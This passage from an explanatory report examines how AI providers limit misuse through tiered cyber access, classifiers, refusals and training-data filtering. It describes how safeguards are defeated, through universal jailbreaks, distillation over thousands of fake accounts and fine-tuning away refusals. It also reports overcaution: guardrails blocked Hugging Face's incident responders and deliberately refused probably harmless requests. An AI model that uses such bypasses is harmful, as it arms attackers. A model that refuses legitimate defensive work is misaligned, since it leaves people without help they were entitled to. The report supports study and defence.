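The last step is revocation. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the tester's next request is then handled under the ordinary rules or not at all. The tester still keeps any exploit that Claude has already written. Revocation also requires somebody to notice the problem. Anthropic shut out the April contractors quickly once it knew about them, but by then they had had plenty of time to use the model.

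Hosted access works only while the provider keeps reviewing applications, reading alerts and closing accounts. An air gap works without constant attention, as long as nobody carries the wrong thing across it. But a hosted system can stay connected and serve millions of people, which the isolated networks that Thiergart and colleagues designed cannot do. Hosting also depends on guarding the weights, since a thief who had them could run the system without any of these checks.

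### Who gets the strongest cyber models

As of late 2026, the most elaborate user tiers are for computer security. In August OpenAI divided its security programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removed the filters around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Red added models trained specifically for security work, the newest of which was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

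OpenAI tested how often the models would respond to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. Blue access made almost no difference because the model itself still refused these requests. It can help with milder work that the filters would otherwise block. The test did not measure the quality of the answers.

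With hosted access, the public and Red customers can send the same request and get opposite results. OpenAI cannot separate the knowledge that defenders need from the knowledge that attackers need, so it bases access on who the user is.

The restrictions tightened as the models improved. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but reserve its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's help page, by the end of November Blue customers got the ordinary safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had Red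 approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they needed Red itself. Blue approval therefore gives access to less of OpenAI's best technology than it did in August.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, came out on 5 November under still tighter limits. Customers need a separate approval in addition to Red approval. Johnson reports that OpenAI added identity and account checks, and more frequent checks with its own systems for high-risk requests. The model's test results help explain the caution. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and turned 948 of them into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has described the first group of customers only as limited, without giving a number, and plans to extend the model to all Red customers.

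Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software. By Anthropic's count, the project began in April 2026 with about 50 members and grew to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new members came from 15 countries (CyberScoop, *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was cautious because a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

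In October Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with the three tiers that the security firm's tester would meet. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier general models | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the Astra models; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | None stated |
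| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | None by default |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | 75 per organisation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 per organisation |

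Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access. If all 200 did so and filled every seat, about 5,000 people would have access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews every applicant with the US government.

The two companies' criteria partly overlap. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it warns that buying its products does not guarantee admission. Anthropic is more specific about whom it may turn away. An October version of its help page listed organisations whose main business is not defence and those it cannot verify. Anthropic also considers whether a country's laws could force an organisation to hand over its access. It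 is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access keeps the weights in the provider's hands, but a rival can still learn from the model's answers. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions, stores the replies and trains its own model to give similar ones. The replies are especially useful if they include the steps by which the stronger model reached its conclusions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation gets around the controls when somebody does it to a model that they may use but not copy, and each question may look ordinary.

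In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reported this in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs and described one Alibaba operation of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

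Given these figures, a quota on each account would probably not have helped much. Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily reach. The actual traffic was surely less even, but a limit low enough to stop it would also have stopped many honest customers. To find such a campaign, the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are connected, perhaps from similar questions or shared payment details.

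Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six firms, which they say have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They add that the firms spread their requests over several providers and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks an attempt, so each provider sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have begun working together on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

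The number of questions the copiers asked is clearer than how much ability the copies gained. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and say it saves them time and money. But leading models train on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied ones cannot replace that training, although they may do a lot to shape a model's reasoning and habits afterwards. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how important the practice is to China's AI sector as a whole. The American companies have a commercial interest in the outcome because they are accusing competitors.

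Even a partial copy may be enough to undermine controls on misuse. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and its new owner can publish the weights. The original developer then cannot stop misuse by closing accounts.

### Accounts that change hands

An identity check establishes who opened an account but not who is using it. The three agencies describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hold working accounts and forward requests from people the provider would refuse. Other intermediaries combine many customers' traffic and strip out identifying details. Some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among a team of developers. ClawBeat also lists stolen credit cards and API keys, as well as transcripts of other people's conversations, which can be bought from resellers without an account with the provider.

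A company may also pass an identity check honestly. According to 台灣產經新聞網, the *Financial Times* reported in July that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal because US export rules covered mainland China but not Singapore. OpenAI said that it prohibits direct access from China but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services from permitted countries. The providers knew who their customers were, but they could not tell from an identity document whether the services would be used only in Singapore.

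The restricted programmes are meant to tie each account to its holder. Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small devices that users need to log in, for individual Daybreak accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also checks that requests come from approved network addresses. Both companies forbid customers to pass on their access. Measures such as security keys and address checks work well against a thief who has stolen a password, but less well against a customer who deliberately lends out the account, since that customer can also lend the key or type in somebody else's questions.

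The small size of these programmes is probably a better protection. A provider with a few hundred vetted customers can learn what each one normally does, and none can hide among millions of others. Campaigns that need 25,000 accounts are impractical in programmes this small. But the protection weakens as a provider adds customers, and both companies intend to add more.

### The objection about power

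As a provider gains control, more depends on its judgment. Shevlane considers this the obvious criticism of his proposal, since developers with products to sell would decide which capabilities other people may have, and might not have to answer to anyone. The same concern applies to the late-2026 tiers, in which Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security firms may work with the best tools. Independent researchers generally cannot apply for the upper tiers, however skilled they are. OpenAI itself writes in *Daybreak* that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

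Shevlane first replies that the developer need not make the decisions about access. Governments could set the rules, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, or a neutral third party could decide. He then questions whether giving everyone a copy would spread power at all, using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a freedom to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it, and a power if they can change what other people may do. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. If "democratising" AI means that people decide together how to use it, publishing the weights works against democracy, because afterwards nobody can enforce a joint decision.

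## Layered guardrails on a hosted service

A provider can vet a few hundred security firms, but not the hundreds of millions of people who use the leading AI services. For most users, it relies on guardrails, which block or discourage particular uses of a system they can already access. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

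Every guardrail fails sometimes, so providers use several. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check the traffic, and later detection and disruption of abuse. People get past these with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole field, such as chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues consider this kind the most dangerous. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot check whether they are right, so a single answer is of little use.

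### Refusals trained into the model

During training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests. The resulting refusals need no extra software and can be based on the whole conversation. But the model's input usually doesn't identify the user or show that the same person has just tried the request in ten other conversations.

These refusals vary greatly in strength. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a Claude model with no other protection refused only 14 percent of jailbreak attempts. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. The two companies used different attacks, so these figures cannot be used to rank their models. They are also weak evidence of how the models would handle attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

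A model trained to refuse more may also refuse harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra responds more safely to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained it to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as high risk, so the stricter rule does not apply to other customers.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

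A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI system that judges whether a text is harmful. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built theirs by first writing a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers used software to translate and rephrase these examples and add known jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the results and a large amount of harmless text. They can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

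One classifier checks the request. Another scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold, so the user may receive only the harmless beginning of an answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a lower bound of about 3,200. Nobody got more than six answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, and nobody got all ten at even half that detail. One report at first seemed to show a successful attack, but it was explained by a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

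The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a second version and tested it automatically instead of with thousands of hours of human attacks. It refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, raised refusals of real customers' requests by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power. The researchers therefore did not show the impressive human test result and the tolerable refusal rate in the same system.

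Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had exposed gaps in the old design, so they replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they then split the checking into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic, passing anything suspicious to a better classifier.

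In the final version, the first-stage check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produces as it runs. In the researchers' example, a probe takes about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of real traffic to the second stage. The table compares the four systems. Here, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

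| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Added computing cost (old design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, request and answer checked separately | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing power, but the gain in protection is less certain because its figure is based on a single jailbreak. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

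In about 1,736 hours, no participant found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Participants had also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

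Attackers who get past the guardrails may receive worse answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on a hard science test, but 32.3 and 49 percent under two of the jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find jailbreaks that degrade the answers less.

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals in a million requests. If one request in 100,000 came from somebody seeking help with a weapon, ten of the million would be such requests, and at least 490 of the refusals would affect innocent people. That is probably acceptable for protection against biological weapons, since few customers ask about anything close to them. The tradeoff is harder in computer security, because defenders routinely ask for things that look dangerous.

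Anthropic divided cyber requests into four groups for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. It intends always to block the worst, such as requests to write ransomware. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing, which are legitimate work for many professionals, until it can better limit them to people it trusts. It lets through many lower-risk requests and intends to allow all clearly benign ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers also have a "safety margin", meaning Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The user is told when a request is blocked, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

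Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed these safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model until July. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every weaker model it tested could also produce the one exploit in Amazon's report. But it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, accepting that this would flag more routine coding and debugging by mistake. It later loosened the rules, and Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

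### Review across conversations, and suspension

Refusals and classifiers mostly act on one conversation at a time. A later review of the provider's records can catch a user who asks for the parts of an attack on different days. The review can use slower and more expensive methods, but by the time it happens the user may already have the answers. It also requires examining the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Attackers who split their work among several accounts or providers are hard to catch this way, as the distillation campaigns showed.

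For Astra, OpenAI improved how its safeguards use context from other conversations, and it monitors more of that context for high-risk users. It published percentages for the model's refusals but not for this review of other conversations, and it did not say how many accounts it suspends. Outsiders therefore know much less about how well these later layers work than about the refusals.

Suspension acts on the account instead of the request. It depends on the other layers to detect misuse, and it fails if the user can easily open another account. A mistaken suspension also does more harm than a false refusal, because the customer loses the whole service. OpenAI's stricter refusals for high-risk users are a milder alternative when the evidence is weak.

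### The arithmetic of layers and repeated attempts

Suppose a service has three layers and each misses one harmful attempt in ten. If their failures are independent, the share of harmful attempts that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Independence between layers is a strong assumption. An attempt that gets past one layer is probably unusual in some way, and the same oddity may help it past the next, particularly if the developer trained both layers on similar examples. If the first layer misses 10 percent of attempts, and the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, get past all three. That is 25 times the 0.1 percent that would get through if each layer independently missed 10 percent.

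There is some evidence of such overlap. In OpenAI's August test, removing the filters raised the share of advanced cyber requests that GPT-5.6 Sol answered from 1.5 to only 2.0 percent. So the filters stopped only about a quarter of the requests that the model itself did not refuse, though the half-point difference may be noise.

A second guardrail adds more protection when it works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their probe and two separate classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. The two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the better classifier's. Pairing the probe with that classifier also protected the model better than pairing the two classifiers, and used less compute.

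Someone who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even with a 0.1 percent chance per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. At 2.5 percent per attempt, 28 attempts give a better than even chance.

Suspending accounts after failed attempts is therefore important, and it adds much more to good layers than to poor ones. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts, each account has about a 1 percent chance of success, and an attacker needs 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. With the weaker layers that let through 2.5 percent of attempts, an account has a 22 percent chance of success before it closes.

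Opening a hundred accounts may be a serious obstacle for one person, particularly if each needs a different identity document, but the organisers of the distillation campaigns had about 25,000. The provider also cannot ban everyone after ten refusals, because at a false refusal rate of 0.05 percent, an honest customer would reach ten after about 20,000 requests, which a busy company's software can easily send. The provider has to consider how serious the blocked requests were and how close together they came.

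Real attempts are not independent either. Attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it. But the provider can fix a hosted service for everyone at once if it hears about the jailbreak. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme for responding to new findings, and Anthropic announced a team to watch for reports at all hours.

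### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. They were becoming harder to find, at least in some fields. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a rise from roughly ten minutes to seven hours.

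Davies, who works at AISI, also found that models' general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Protection seems to depend more on how much work the developer puts into it. Developers focus that work mainly on the gravest dangers. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

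In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its experts tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI says it then made its classifiers considerably more robust for GPT-5.6.

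FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test that ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. The testers estimated what an attacker using their software would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, they estimated that $58 was enough for every field they tested, and $24 for cyber alone. Their estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

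These prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A price of $14,000 would not deter a criminal group that expects to earn millions, so the figure mainly indicates protection against casual misuse. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, get caught or find a weak one. How much the weak model helps them depends on what it can do without its guardrails.

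Testers and developers do not always agree on what counts as defeating a guardrail. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the others don't count. The scale would make disputes easier to settle, but developers benefit from low scores, and the first score requires judging what rival models can already do.

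### When guardrails stop defenders

After OpenAI's test model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The team first tried leading AI models from commercial providers, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

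The team turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running it there also kept the attack data and the credentials within the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of model attracted more attention than the attack.

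Such refusals are mistakes under Anthropic's published categories, which list log analysis and incident response as benign. (Hugging Face's disclosure does not name the providers, so Anthropic's models may not have been involved.) But Anthropic also prohibits developing malware and setting up the channels attackers use to control it, and records of a real attack are full of both. A provider often cannot tell from the text alone whether the sender wants to repeat the attack or clean up after it.

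A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals of people who are responding to an attack. If one request in 10,000 came from such a person, and the guardrails refused all of those requests, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. To notice, providers would have to measure refusals for this group separately.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cautions against concluding too much from the case. Nobody ran the same analysis on both guarded and unguarded models, and nobody knows how often guardrails block responders or how long it would take to get an exception. The case does show that guardrails can block responders during a real emergency, at a company that knows AI well.

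Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It did not conclude that providers should drop their guardrails. Defenders would not need any provider's permission to use their own model, but they would need suitable computers and people who can run it, which many hospitals and small firms do not have.

Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode that the provider authorises for responders whose identity it knows. Each authorisation would cover one incident. The responders would work in an isolated workspace, the provider would keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and somebody would review the use afterwards. The provider would have to check identities in advance, because an application for Anthropic's Red Team Access can take two weeks or more, but the break-in at Hugging Face unfolded over a weekend.

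An intruder could also use the emergency mode. The one at Hugging Face had already stolen credentials from the company's systems. Commey therefore wants providers to test whether the mode stays secure when an attacker has the responder's credentials. Providers might guard against this by requiring approval from a second person on a device outside the affected network. Responders would still have to send the attack records to the provider, which Hugging Face avoided by running the model itself.

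## Limits built into a copy the user holds

In the 1990s, film studios wanted to sell DVDs without letting buyers copy them. They encrypted each film with the Content Scramble System and gave every licensed player a secret key. Each disc held several hundred copies of the key to its film, each encrypted with a different player key, so that any licensed manufacturer's players could decrypt one. A program without a player key could read only scrambled data.

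A DVD player had to contain everything needed to unlock an encrypted disc, and it was in the buyer's home. In 1999 programmers extracted the key from a software player whose maker, Xing, had hidden it badly. That October Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs. The studios could make future discs reject Xing's key, but they could not change the discs they had already sold. Within weeks other programmers worked out how to recover keys without any player, because the keys were short and the cipher was weak. A stronger cipher would have delayed this but not solved the basic problem. Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third, but the buyer of a DVD is both the person who must be able to read it and the person the studio wants to keep out.

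A developer who publishes a model's weights has the same problem as a studio that sells DVDs. The developer cannot see what people ask the model, and any classifier that comes with the weights is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. A jailbreak found next year will still work on copies downloaded today. Unlike the studio, which has to put the film on the DVD, the developer can at least try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material.

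### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on larger models than earlier public studies had used. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text and others on a version without documents on biology that could help with weapons. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the total. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of these documents, and added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the missing biology, in one format no better than chance, and about as well on everything else.

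The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. This took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the main rival method.

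*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), however, estimates that a run of ten thousand steps takes nearly ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50, based on the hardware that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The paper concludes that somebody could reverse the filter for less than $100. This assumes an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

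Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran their own test on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their other abilities almost intact, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

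The cost rose with model size. At the same prices, restoring the 150-million-parameter model cost between $1 and $2, and the 650-million-parameter model about $15. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it grew only in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than their biggest would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000, which would stop most hobbyists but not a state or a rich criminal group. That is a very rough guess from a few small protein models. The estimates also leave out the work of finding the data, which is easy for viral proteins because most are in public databases. Where the data is not public, guarding it may protect better than filtering it, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to it as an additional safeguard.

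A user may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and apply the passages. A user can therefore supply some of the missing knowledge by attaching a search tool. As the researchers point out, the same user could have searched without the model, so it adds less than a model that already knows the subject.

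### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had tried to reduce the model's ability to hack. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this ability to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

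The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

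The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.2 points K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained on its predecessor. Most of the skill seems to come with being good at programming. The comparison also covers only the model as released. An owner could give it security exercises again, starting from a model that already programs very well.

Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with models people can already use. It aims not to extend what hackers can do, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so a hacker who wants the strongest free model would not choose K3.1 Pro. By that standard the cuts were worth making, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model.

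Trained refusals would not have added much protection, judging by the predecessor, Kimi K3. When British and American government evaluators tested that model, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss-120b had even less effect. The company roughly halved how much of several biology datasets it used, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. This may be the ineffective attempt on gpt-oss that Casper and colleagues mention. It is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model trained on half as many articles about a subject can still learn most of it. O'Brien and colleagues removed such documents altogether.

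### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers first used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying, which reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left it as capable as before.

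They then trained this version further in biology and hacking. For biology they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. Its scores rose considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by a single point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the others. For hacking they trained it on 264 practice challenges, which barely changed its scores. Neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as using time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches.

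OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI could therefore publish the model even though it knew the refusals would not last.

This is a sensible way to decide on a release, because it evaluates the model an attacker could end up with. But the result applies only to that model. Fourteen months later, anyone could obtain an open-weight model that wrote working exploits for most of the real flaws in Moonshot's test. Wallace and colleagues also caution against comparing each release only with what is already available. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like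 a large step.

### Training the weights to resist alteration

Because refusals are easy to remove, researchers have looked for training methods that make the weights hard to change. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the internal signals that dangerous text produces in the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that it complements filtering, because models with both defences often failed the biology questions even when given the passage containing the answer. None of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

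Suppressing a subject throughout training seems to work better than removing it afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured resistance by counting the tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

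The table gives these counts, in millions of tokens, for four sizes of model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) developed token filtering, which removes single words and fragments instead of whole documents. RMU is an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after training.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
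|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering only | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with each increase in size. The side effects were modest, although the model lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training data, and anyone able to fine-tune a model at all could train on that many.

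These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the two studies measured different things. A model can quickly learn to predict the wording of medical articles before it can answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi saw signs of this when their suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the merely filtered one, even after a much longer attack. How long such a defence appears to last therefore depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a successful attack.

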